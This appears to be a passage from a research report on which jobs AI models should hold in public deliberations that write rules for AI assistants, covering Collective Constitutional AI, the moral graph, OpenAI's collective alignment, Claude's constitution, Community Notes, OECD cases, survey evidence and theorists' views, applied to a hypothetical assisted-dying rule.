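When people draft and rank statements themselves, they lose the model's speed and its skill with words. For groups of five, the measured loss is small, at least compared with the 2024 machine. For groups of 200, it could be much larger, because few people could take account of 200 opinions in one page. Training may reduce the loss. *Agora* (2026), for example, uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus.

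Having a model draft statements and people judge them preserves most of the value found in these experiments, whether it comes from the writing or the selection, because the model still writes and people can do the selecting. The model can still set the agenda through its drafts, but organisers can weaken this power by putting participants' drafts on the same ballot and allowing amendments.

Remesh, which *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* also describes, comes closest to the opposite arrangement. Participants write short statements, and no model writes any of the rule's wording. The platform combines participants' actual votes with inferred ones to estimate how many people agree with each statement. To catch wrong predictions, organisers could show everyone a few randomly chosen low-scoring statements and compare the real votes with the predicted ones, which would take each person a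 minute or two.

Of the four arrangements, the one in which a single model both drafts and ranks statements is the hardest to check. If the model tends to write drafts that favour explaining the law and also tends to overestimate how many people want this, its predictions will confirm its drafts. *Habermolt* (2026) spreads both jobs more widely by giving each participant a personal AI agent. Any agent may submit a statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and every agent ranks the full list. This is an improvement because no central model controls the options. But if most of the agents run on the same language model, 200 of them may miss the same position, and none of them will submit it.

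The Habermas Machine as a whole falls between two of these arrangements, because people vote on its last four drafts. An organiser could gradually shift it towards human judgement by predicting fewer votes, showing more drafts or adding drafts by participants. If the model's draft still won against good human ones, this would show that people liked it, but not that it was unbiased. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers often preferred AI versions of their own opinions that readers found more extreme.

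## The jobs models have held in actual processes

Unlike researchers running an experiment, who decide in advance which job the model gets, organisers of a real process decide as they go along, and the model can end up with more than one job. Four projects that AI developers ran or supported have published enough detail to show who wrote the candidate statements, who grouped them, who chose between them and who wrote the final text.

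### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 US adults submitted 1,127 statements on a modified version of Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. No language model wrote, grouped or chose the statements.

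The researchers had considerable influence instead. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some removed statements were serious proposals. For example, the researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, which was reasonable but took an option off the ballot.

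Ordinary software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

A statement scores 0.74 if 86 per cent of each group supports it. It scores only 0.38 if 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group support it, even if about three-quarters of all participants agree with it. The rule therefore gives a minority some protection, as long as the minority is large and distinct enough for the software to treat it as a group.

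The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups would just have missed it. This figure resulted from matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a judgement about how much agreement was enough. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in that document and took the highest-ranked public statements until they had the same number, partly to make it more likely that their usual training method would work.

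Researchers also merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The comparison is weaker than the original requirement, because if both responses are disrespectful, the model only learns to prefer the less disrespectful one. Huang and colleagues describe no further vote on the reworded text.

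The researchers used a language model only in training, where they left it to compare possible responses against the principles and settle any conflicts between those principles. In the assisted-dying case, one principle might favour answering every adult fully and another protecting people in distress. The 200 participants could write both without a model's help, but a model would still decide which one prevails when a desperate user asks about the law. If organisers want to keep models out of judging, the rule has to specify which principle prevails in the hardest conflicts.

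The model trained on the public text did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. This suggests that a developer can keep models out of the drafting without harming the product. It does not show whether a model would have drafted a better or worse text, because the comparison was with principles that a developer had selected. The tests also did not measure how closely either model followed its principles.

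### An interviewer that wrote the answers

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises the public constitution as vague, citing "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" as an example. Its researchers, supported by an OpenAI programme on democratic input, gave a model much more to do.

One study recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three difficult messages that a chatbot might receive, such as a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering, and sometimes about their own experiences or people they admired. From the interview, it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. People could edit the card until they were satisfied,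 and 97 per cent ended up with one.

The interviewer went beyond clarifying what participants said, because it had to produce a different kind of statement. The researchers regard "Abortion is murder" as an ideological slogan and not a value, so the model had to ask what personal concern lay behind it. A participant in the assisted-dying process might say that the assistant should decline because it is wrong to help someone die. A card about staying close to people who suffer might describe something she cares about deeply, and she might happily approve it, but it would leave out her proposal that the assistant should decline.

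In a survey afterwards, participants overwhelmingly agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, even if their first message had seemed ideological. This is encouraging, but the experiments by Röttger and colleagues showed that approval does not guarantee accuracy.

GPT-4 had even more influence over what people voted on. It grouped values that might be wiser versions of one another, then wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link between the two values to what they call a moral graph.

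The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. Eighty-five values make 3,570 possible pairs, and 500 people who read three stories each can have considered at most 1,500 of them. GPT-4's grouping therefore kept most comparisons from reaching a vote. The stories were also one-sided by design, since the prompts aimed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. This resembles the Yale experiment, in which moderators read out arguments for only one option. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by also writing each story in reverse. If most readers thought the person had become wiser in both directions, the storytelling would explain their judgments.

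PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then ranked the values. If people vote that A is wiser than B, and others vote that D is wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. This uses the votes efficiently, but it also lets one persuasive story lift a value above others that nobody compared with it.

The graph has an advantage over a list of general principles, because each link applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants liked the result, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from people's interviews. GPT-4 would still write the cards, but it would have much less scope to argue for one value over another.

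### From ranked responses to proposed rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four AI-generated responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. The drafting began after they had finished.

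A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Spec. It agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time, which OpenAI takes as a sign that people largely agree with the Spec. But the figure also depends on the model. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so the model may have agreed with people even where the text was unclear or unhelpful. OpenAI could measure this by running the model without the Spec and checking how far agreement falls.

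OpenAI tested two ways of turning the remaining disagreements into proposed rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to participants' choices. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether people's written reasons supported those changes. Models did some of the judging in both versions but drafted rules only in the automated one.

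The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated version missed this. That clause could be the most important one in a rule about assisted dying. However, a researcher can't read the responses of a million people. OpenAI also tried two automated methods, one that read conversations in large batches and one that read them one at a time, and both produced many of the same proposals. This agreement is weak confirmation if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote both sets.

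People on OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. The research team revised the proposals by hand, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. Their reasons included risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. Participants never saw the proposals, and OpenAI accepts that it would have to ask them to find out whether it had understood them correctly.

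Asking them would not have been difficult. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had already reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. If 1,000 people each read four of 20 proposals, every proposal would have 200 readers, and its measured support would typically be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true figure.

### A constitution with models among its authors

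The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is the most direct example of models helping to write their own rules, although it did not come from a public process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, these models commented on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text" for the human authors. Askell wrote most of the document, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The acknowledgements do not identify which passages began as a model's draft.

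Models also help apply the constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to create training data and rank possible responses, which Anthropic can then use to train later versions. Claude models have commented on the rules, drafted some of them and judged responses against them.

Some of this circularity is deliberate. Askell and colleagues want Claude to endorse its values on reflection, because they think merely imposed values may give way under pressure. They ask current models for feedback partly to find out where the models disagree. This is a serious reason to consult a model, but it supports asking for comments more than for drafts. A model's objections can be informative even if the model is biased, but its approval is less so, because a model trained on one constitution will probably like a new one that resembles it. If Anthropic published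 the models' drafts next to the final text, outsiders could judge how much the models contributed.

| Project | Who wrote the candidates | Who grouped them | Who chose | Who wrote the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, plus 21 statements by researchers | Researchers merged statements; software grouped people by their votes | Participants voted; researchers set the cut-off | Researchers, mostly in participants' words |
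| Moral graph | GPT-4, with edits by participants | GPT-4 | Participants, after reading GPT-4's stories | No single text |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Models wrote the responses; a model and a researcher proposed rules | A model and a researcher looked for patterns | Participants ranked responses; staff chose the rules | OpenAI staff |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic staff and Claude models | Nobody | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff |

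The public did not vote on the finished text in any of these projects. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, such a vote limits a sole drafter, and without it only the organiser can check the drafter. Keeping models out of the drafting in these projects would have given more power to the developers' staff and researchers, and not necessarily to the public.

### Models that write and people who rate

The social network X divides the work more strictly in Community Notes, a system that lets users add context to misleading posts. In 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI writers that propose notes, while people's ratings decide which ones appear.

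The rating rule looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It estimates each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. A note appears when that score is high enough. Notes from an AI writer that favours one side will therefore tend not to appear, unless raters on both sides share its bias or fail to notice it. The rule can't correct for the posts that the AI writers ignore.

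This arrangement suits fact-checking better than setting values. Raters can often check a note against a source, but they can't look up whether an assistant should mention palliative care first when a user asks about assisted dying. If raters can't agree on a note, X leaves the post without one. An assistant has to respond in some way, so if the 200 participants reject every draft rule, the developer's current rule stays in force. A model that drafts rules therefore has more power than one that drafts notes, even if people judge the drafts in both cases.

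### Fifty public processes

Governments have mostly used models for more modest jobs. The OECD's 50 cases come from 22 countries and appear in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a joint study with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The table lists the study's nine kinds of use.

| Use | Typical task | Closest mediator job |
|---|---|---|
| Information development | Writing material about a process, or helping people draft contributions | Clarifying |
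| Sense-making | Sorting and summarising comments | Grouping and summarising |
| Translation | Letting people take part in their own language | Translating |
| Transcription | Turning speech into text, or text into speech | Translating |
| Virtual assistance | Answering questions about how to take part | Clarifying |
| Moderation | Detecting spam and hate speech | Judging, if it removes proposals |
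| Facilitation | Sharing out speaking time and finding common ground | Running the discussion |
| Simulation | Creating images or scenarios of policy options | Clarifying |
| Participation architecture | Building platforms that map opinions | Grouping and summarising |

The comparison in the last column is this report's own. Judging by their labels, none of the nine uses involves drafting the common text or choosing between versions. The OECD found that sense-making, virtual assistance and translation were the most widespread uses, and most governments still use AI in one-off projects or pilots.

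But the labels understate what some of the tools do. The OECD calls the Habermas Machine a facilitator, although the tool drafts statements and predicts votes. The OECD also lists under sense-making a Massachusetts platform that is testing a tool to rank people's comments on bills. Democratic Commons has a similar problem. One of the uses Reber lists for it is to identify the ten priorities with the most agreement before a presidential election. A model that estimated this agreement instead of counting votes would be doing some of the judging.

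The OECD's evidence of benefit is mainly about time and access. Officials in Cambridge, UK, estimated that a sense-making tool halved the time they needed to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design. An experiment on Madrid's participation platform reduced information overload, though the summaries needed more work. These gains are useful but don't show that people reached better decisions. The OECD found its cases through desk research and warns against generalising from them.

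One case resembles the restricted version of the assisted-dying process. In Deschutes County, Oregon, 30 residents met over two weekends to discuss youth homelessness. An AI platform supported the facilitators with transcription, analysis and information material. The residents produced 23 recommendations, with approval above 77 per cent. Ordinary people can therefore agree on a substantial text when AI mainly supports the facilitators. However, 30 people can discuss wording together in a way that 200 can't, and separate recommendations are easier to write than a single rule whose parts must fit together.

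### A platform that limits live interventions

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform restricts its AI tools by design. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, more than 30,000 people used the platform to deliberate between 2018 and 2025. They included 1,602 people in four countries who discussed generative AI in October 2023, and 911 in five countries who discussed AI agents a year later.

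The platform manages discussion without a named, speaking AI moderator. People join a visible queue and usually speak for up to 45 seconds. The platform privately prompts anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes. Participants vote on whether to move to the next topic, and fixed rules end a topic if it runs 20 per cent over time. If the software detects possible abuse, it polls the other people in the room before alerting a human supervisor.

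The platform sends prompts to quiet participants without anyone's approval, and some of these prompts mention neglected arguments. It randomly skips some prompts to measure how well they work, which is a good safeguard. Organisers could use the same method to check for steering, by comparing the final opinions of groups that did and did not receive a prompt about a particular argument.

The restriction is easier to keep because these deliberations rarely need a common text. In a Deliberative Poll, participants answer a survey before and after the discussion and don't have to agree. When groups do produce something, it is usually questions for experts, which participants write, rank and edit themselves. Someone still has to reduce the questions from all the groups to a short list. The platform can select questions that people submitted, or a model can write new ones that represent clusters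 of similar questions. The 200 participants would face the same choice if each small group wrote its own version of the assisted-dying rule. Organisers are most tempted to let a model draft when they have to combine the work of many groups.

### The missing comparison

Two studies come close to showing how a mediator's job affects the result, though neither included a model that drafted or judged. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video call, or to use the Stanford platform, which automates turn-taking and prompts. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions, and a later trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. This suggests that this kind of automated facilitation doesn't necessarily steer people more than a human moderator does.

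The moral graph study compared its process with Polis, where a similar sample of people considered the same abortion question and wrote their own statements. People who had used the moral graph rated their process higher on every question relevant to its legitimacy, such as whether they trusted it. This is some support for giving the model more to do. But the two processes differed in almost everything, including the interviews, the stories and the type of result, so the higher ratings can't be credited to GPT-4's writing. The ratings also don't show whether GPT-4 changed what people concluded.

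No process here gave comparable groups the same question and changed only the model's job. The differences between the public constitution of 2023 and Anthropic's constitution of 2026 could come from who wrote the first drafts, but also from the participants, the purpose or three years of progress in AI. Organisers of the assisted-dying process could isolate the effect of the model's job by randomly dividing the 200 participants into 40 groups of five, letting a model draft the rule in half of them and restricting it to facilitation in the other half. New participants who had not interacted with any model could then vote on the rules without knowing who had written them. Their votes would show how much the restriction lowers the rules' quality, and any consistent difference in content would show the direction of any bias from the model's drafting.

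## What participants accept and where theorists draw the line

Organisers might keep a model out of drafting and judging simply because people object to it in those roles, however good its rules are. Surveys give some idea of how strongly people object. Theorists offer reasons for a restriction that don't depend on how participants feel, and they draw the line in different places.

### Twelve tasks, done by people or by AI

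The most detailed evidence on willingness to take part comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks drawn at random from a list of twelve, such as summarising contributions, translating and checking facts. AI would do the task in three of the descriptions, and people would do it in the other three. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining a deliberation session run that way. They also answered five questions about the session's quality, including whether it would be fair and whether they would trust it.

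AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, from about 4.1 to 3.8, and perceived quality by 0.29 points. These drops are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether acceptance falls as the model gains influence. None of the twelve tasks was to write a common text or choose between candidate texts; the closest were summarising contributions and aggregating opinions and preferences. Respondents were especially hesitant about AI in these two tasks and in highlighting or mapping arguments, which suggests they object more when the model works on what people have said. But they rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones, although a fact-checker also adds content that can favour one side.

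The comparison between tasks was exploratory, and only about 460 people rated each version of each task. With samples that size, the drops in interest for two tasks would have to differ by about 0.36 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is more than the average drop, so the study can't rank the tasks reliably.

An earlier German experiment, by Starke and Lünich (2020), varied the AI's authority more directly. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, participants considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them, and they consistently considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate. A model that drafts a rule for people to vote on falls between support and replacement, and neither experiment shows whether people would accept it.

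### Who stays away

In the 2025 survey, interest fell more among people who thought AI was riskier, by a further 0.13 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk. Interest would drop by about 0.47 points for a person one standard deviation more worried than average, but by only about 0.13 points for a person one standard deviation less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it follows attitudes to AI rather than familiar differences such as education.

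In most deliberations this would be a problem of equal access, but in a value-setting process it could also change the rule, because the people who stay away are the ones most worried about AI. Suppose 100 worried people and 100 others would have joined the assisted-dying process. The worried people prefer a rule at 0.4 on average, because they want the assistant to say less, and the others prefer 0.6. If the announcement of an AI mediator keeps 20 of the worried people away, the average preference rises from 0.5 to about 0.51 before the model edits anything. This shift is small, and no check on the model itself would detect it, but organisers can prevent it by recruiting for a balance of attitudes to AI, as they already do for age and region.

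The survey measured stated interest, and people who say they are less interested may still take part. But Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that using AI where people distrust it could undermine trust in the whole process. They compare this to electronic voting, where the technology exists but a lack of trust has held back its adoption.

### Satisfied participants can still be steered

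People who have used an AI mediator are more positive. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Sharoff points out that the German respondents never saw any AI output. Both results can be right if people are reluctant when invited but satisfied afterwards. Organisers who need a representative group have to worry about the reluctance first.

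Neither result is evidence that a mediator is neutral. Acceptance measures whether a process feels legitimate, and participants can be steered without feeling pressured. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally biased. An organiser who chose a mediator by asking participants how neutral it seemed might therefore choose the one that agreed with them most.

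High approval of a text is also ambiguous. In a test of generative social choice, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reply that approval alone can't show whether generated statements make real progress, because the statements may just be vague enough to hide disagreement. All 200 participants could vote for "The assistant should treat every user with compassion" and still disagree about whether it should explain the law.

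### Finding agreement or writing it

Enríquez and colleagues base their restriction on the difference between discovering agreement and generating it. A group learns something about itself when software finds that people on both sides support a sentence a participant wrote, but a model that writes the sentence may be doing the group's work. They think the benefits of deliberation come from people's own effort to understand each other and justify their views. An AI system that produces a consensus without this effort may achieve agreement without the learning that makes the agreement valuable and gives people a reason to be bound by it. Enríquez and colleagues would therefore let AI make information easier to access, but not speed up the work of weighing it.

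This argument would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model, so evidence that a drafting model is neutral doesn't refute it. It also doesn't depend on circularity, so it is a separate reason for the same restriction.

The distinction is harder to apply to whole projects than to single steps. One of their examples of discovery is a project by Konya and colleagues that looked for statements with support across demographic groups. According to Lazar and Manuali's more detailed description, people ranked some of the statements, and the system extrapolated their preferences to the rest. A language model then summarised the statements with the least disagreement, and the project used this summary to generate new policy proposals. Experts and participants later revised the proposals, and the public voted on them. Some of the agreement the project discovered therefore rested on predicted preferences,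 and the project also generated text.

Another of their examples, an experiment by Enríquez, raises a different difficulty. A model asked people to set out the arguments for their own views and added no outside information. People became less extreme, and felt as much in control as those in the other conditions. This is clearly facilitation, but making people less extreme can still change the group's result. Suppose 60 of the 200 participants are at 1, 20 are at 0 and the rest are at 0.5. If the questions move everyone at either end 0.1 towards the middle, the group's average falls by 0.02. People may have moved because they thought harder, which wouldn't be steering, but organisers can't establish that merely by showing that the model supplied no arguments.

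### What a procedure owes the losing side

Lazar and Manuali start from the idea that members of a democracy have conflicting values, and that a good procedure gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. If the assisted-dying rule passes by 110 votes to 90, the 90 can see how they lost, but if a language model combines everyone's opinions into a consensus statement, they can't inspect how it did so or rule out bias or tampering. Grossi makes a similar objection to summaries that nobody can reproduce.

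This is a strong argument against letting a model judge. It is weaker against letting a model draft if people can vote on the draft and propose alternatives, because the losing side can then see the votes. But the losing side could still ask why those options were on the ballot.

Lazar and Manuali would object to predicted votes even if the predictions were accurate. The system infers a person's vote from what they said earlier, so it can miss a change of mind after they meet an opponent. A participant might at first want the assistant to explain the law to anyone, then change their mind after hearing a hospice nurse describe patients whose wish to die passed. A prediction based on their first comment would reflect a view they no longer hold.

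They are more open to summaries, which could help officials take account of far more people. However, they hold a model to a higher standard than a human summariser, who can be held accountable and whose biases are likely to be offset by other people's. They find facilitation "much more benign", but doubt it will achieve much, because deliberation is limited more by people's unwillingness to give up their time than by a shortage of moderators.

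These theorists would largely exempt the assisted-dying process, because they see "little harm" in using language models to help the public design chatbots and care much less about equality in "conversational norms for chatbots" than in the use of state power. On this view, the developer could let a model draft the rule and predict the votes.

The exemption is hard to defend for this rule. How an assistant answers a desperate person matters more than most conversational norms, and the rule would affect many people who had no part in writing it. The stakes may be lower than in government, but the reason for keeping models at a distance is in one respect stronger, because rules for chatbots are especially prone to circularity. The developer has promised to train the next assistant on this rule, whereas a model that helps write a tax law is not normally trained on that law afterwards.

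### Talking to people

The restriction usually concerns who writes the text, but some theorists care more about whom participants talk to. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what people may lose and gain when they deliberate with machines, and notes that the effects on civic education and the experience of being a citizen have received little attention.

Lazar and Manuali suspect that much of the benefit of deliberation comes from meeting in person, because people who face each other feel some responsibility to each other and are more willing to compromise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* takes the opposing view that people may be more honest when they write to a mediator and never meet. For example, a participant might tell a model about her father's last month of life but stay silent in front of strangers, though hearing her tell it might change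 the strangers' minds.

A ban on drafting by AI mediators doesn't ensure that participants talk to each other. A model could interview all 200 participants separately, sort their answers and pass them to a human, who would write the rule.

### Help that makes people better at deliberating

Chwalisz and colleagues classify AI tools by how they affect people's abilities. They list seven capacities that people exercise when they deliberate, including self-reflection, reasoning, collaboration and facilitation. A tool is complementary if it strengthens people's capacities and competitive if it does the work for them. The same tool can be either, depending on how organisers use it.

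For example, they regard a language model's summary as competitive when organisers present it to a group as "what you said", but as complementary when it is a first summary that a facilitator reviews and the group then revises. The model does the same job in both cases, but the second leaves more of the work to people.

Their approach sometimes conflicts with the aim of limiting circularity. They classify AI moderators as competitive if they decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits, because participants and human facilitators then get less practice at running a discussion. Yet a fixed speaking rule is among the easiest things to check for bias. They also approve of AI that points out when a group has ignored a strong objection. This may improve the discussion, but the model has to decide which objections are strong, which leaves more room for bias than a timer does.

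Their claim that people's abilities improve the decision is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. It would be worth testing because the 200 may have to revise the rule a year later. If the first process taught them to write and amend a text, they would need less help from the new assistant.

### Fairness built into the procedure

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* makes the most developed case for letting a model draft and judge. The paper, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes making each part of the Habermas Machine fair instead of banning it.

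The voting rule is the easiest part to make fair, because people can choose it openly and could, for example, give more weight to minorities. A human drafter also weighs people's opinions, but nobody can see the weights. The predicted rankings are harder to make fair. One proposal is to account for uncertainty by having the system consider several possible rankings for each person instead of a single guess. The drafts should also reflect the range of views in the group. The original machine did nothing to ensure this except avoid offering exactly the same draft twice.

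Lazar and Manuali reasonably reply that a transparent count doesn't help much if the ballots are opaque guesses. Letting people correct their predicted rankings would help, but the more they correct, the closer the simulated election comes to a real one.

The DeepMind researchers also suggest that, for large groups, the machine could find common ground first within small tables and then between them, so that people could inspect the statements at each level. The 200 could form 20 tables of ten, then two clusters of ten tables, and finally a single group. Each participant would only have to compare their table's statement with ten opinions, which is an advantage over a single summary of 200. But if the model moves the text 0.02 towards the same side at each of the three levels, the final rule is off by 0.06, while a check at any one level would find only 0.02.

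A more modest proposal keeps a person in charge by having a human facilitator edit the model's draft before the group sees it. The DeepMind researchers argue that this could be useful because participants thought the machine's statements were more impartial than those by human mediators. This is again evidence about how the statements seemed to participants. A facilitator can also easily delete a sentence that goes too far, but has to think of the palliative care clause unprompted if the model left it out. Writing a short outline before reading the draft would make such omissions easier to notice.

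In all these designs, the model's text is a proposal that people can criticise, revise or reject. Neither supporters of these designs nor Enríquez and colleagues want a model to impose a rule, but they disagree about whether people who revise and approve a model's text have done enough of the work themselves.

### Who gains power when the model stops drafting

Whoever writes the rule instead of the model gains the drafter's power. In a value-setting process, that person could easily be an employee of the developer, who may prefer a rule that is easy to comply with or unlikely to cause complaints.

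A developer that lets a model draft also has power, because it chooses the model and writes its instructions. Participants can check a human drafter's work by asking that person to explain a clause and holding them responsible for it. Organisers can check a model by running it again with the opinions reversed, which they can't do with a person.

Such tests need expertise, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. This favours a simple restriction for a city council, because the council can follow it without technical staff. An AI developer has the staff but also an interest in the result, so it would need someone independent to do the testing.

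The best reply to the worry about organisers is to let participants write the rule. If organisers drew a drafting committee of 12 by lot from the 200 participants, a minority of 20 would have no member on it about 27 per cent of the time. The organisers could reserve places for different views, and everyone should be able to propose amendments in either case.

This would still favour people who write well. Sharoff reports that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences in a sample of documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying for readers such as people with intellectual disabilities. Participants who struggle with such language would also struggle to amend a rule written in it. A model could help them phrase their own proposals without writing the common text, though the evidence on rewording shows that this help also carries a risk.

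### Visible drafts and unnoticed nudges

Another objection is that the restriction guards against the wrong danger. People can read a draft and vote it down, but they have no chance to reject a facilitator's influence, such as its choice of questions, if they don't notice it.

Permitted jobs do need as much testing as forbidden ones, but this objection does not justify allowing drafting too. A model must read and condense what 200 people said before it can draft for them, so any bias in that step also reaches the draft. Banning drafting removes one way for the model to influence the rule and adds none, unless organisers become careless because they believe the remaining jobs are neutral.

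Enríquez and colleagues propose safeguards such as having people validate what the model writes. These safeguards help with text that participants can see, but they help much less when the model omits a question.

### A similar line in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws a comparable line for courts. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court. A system can be exempt from this category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers uses such as narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, and preparatory tasks.

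These provisions would not normally cover the assisted-dying process, because a company's consultation about its assistant is neither a court case nor a dispute of this kind. The Act's preamble is still useful for its examples. It treats translating initial documents as preparatory, and polishing the language of a finished document as an improvement to completed human work, which reflects the common view that both tasks are minor. The experiments on rewording cast doubt on the second example, because a model can change how firm an opinion sounds while improving the style. It is safer to apply the general test of whether the system materially influences the decision than to rely on a list of harmless tasks.

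The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which includes using personal data to predict their preferences. In a dispute covered by the Act, a model that predicted how each person would rank the possible settlements would therefore probably count as high-risk, even if its developer described the task as preparatory.

### The assisted-dying process, step by step

Each table entry applies a work's general argument to one step of the process. The entries for Lazar and Manuali omit their exemption for chatbots.

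| Step | Enríquez and colleagues | Lazar and Manuali | Chwalisz and colleagues | *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating comments | Yes, because it includes more people | Yes, if reliable | Yes, because people can respond to each other directly | Yes, because it includes more people |
| Asking questions before the discussion | Yes, if people draw their own conclusions | Probably, as facilitation | Yes, if people examine their own values | Yes, with checks for manipulation |
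| Sharing out turns | Yes, for equal participation | Yes, but with modest benefits | Not with rigid rules | Left to other tools or people |
| Summarising comments | Yes, if minority views survive | Only to a higher standard than for people | Yes, if the group revises the summary | Yes, if people can inspect it |
| Drafting the rule | No, because people should generate the agreement | No, because the losing side can't inspect the process | No, if it replaces the group's own work | Yes, as a proposal that people can reject |
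| Predicting votes | No, if it replaces people's judgement | No, because people must take part themselves | No, because people should form their own judgement | Yes, if people can correct the predictions |

All four would let a model translate and would leave the final decision to people. They disagree most about drafting, but they would disagree less if participants voted on several drafts and had written all but one of them themselves. The losing side could then see that it had lost to a text people preferred, which answers much of Lazar and Manuali's objection. Enríquez and colleagues would not be satisfied if participants chose the model's draft simply because it was the most fluent, since the model would still have written the agreement.

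The disagreement about turns is easier to resolve. Organisers could use a visible queue with a fixed time limit and let each group vote to suspend it, for instance when someone is describing a parent's death. The model would then have no influence over who speaks, and people would still have to decide when to suspend the rule.
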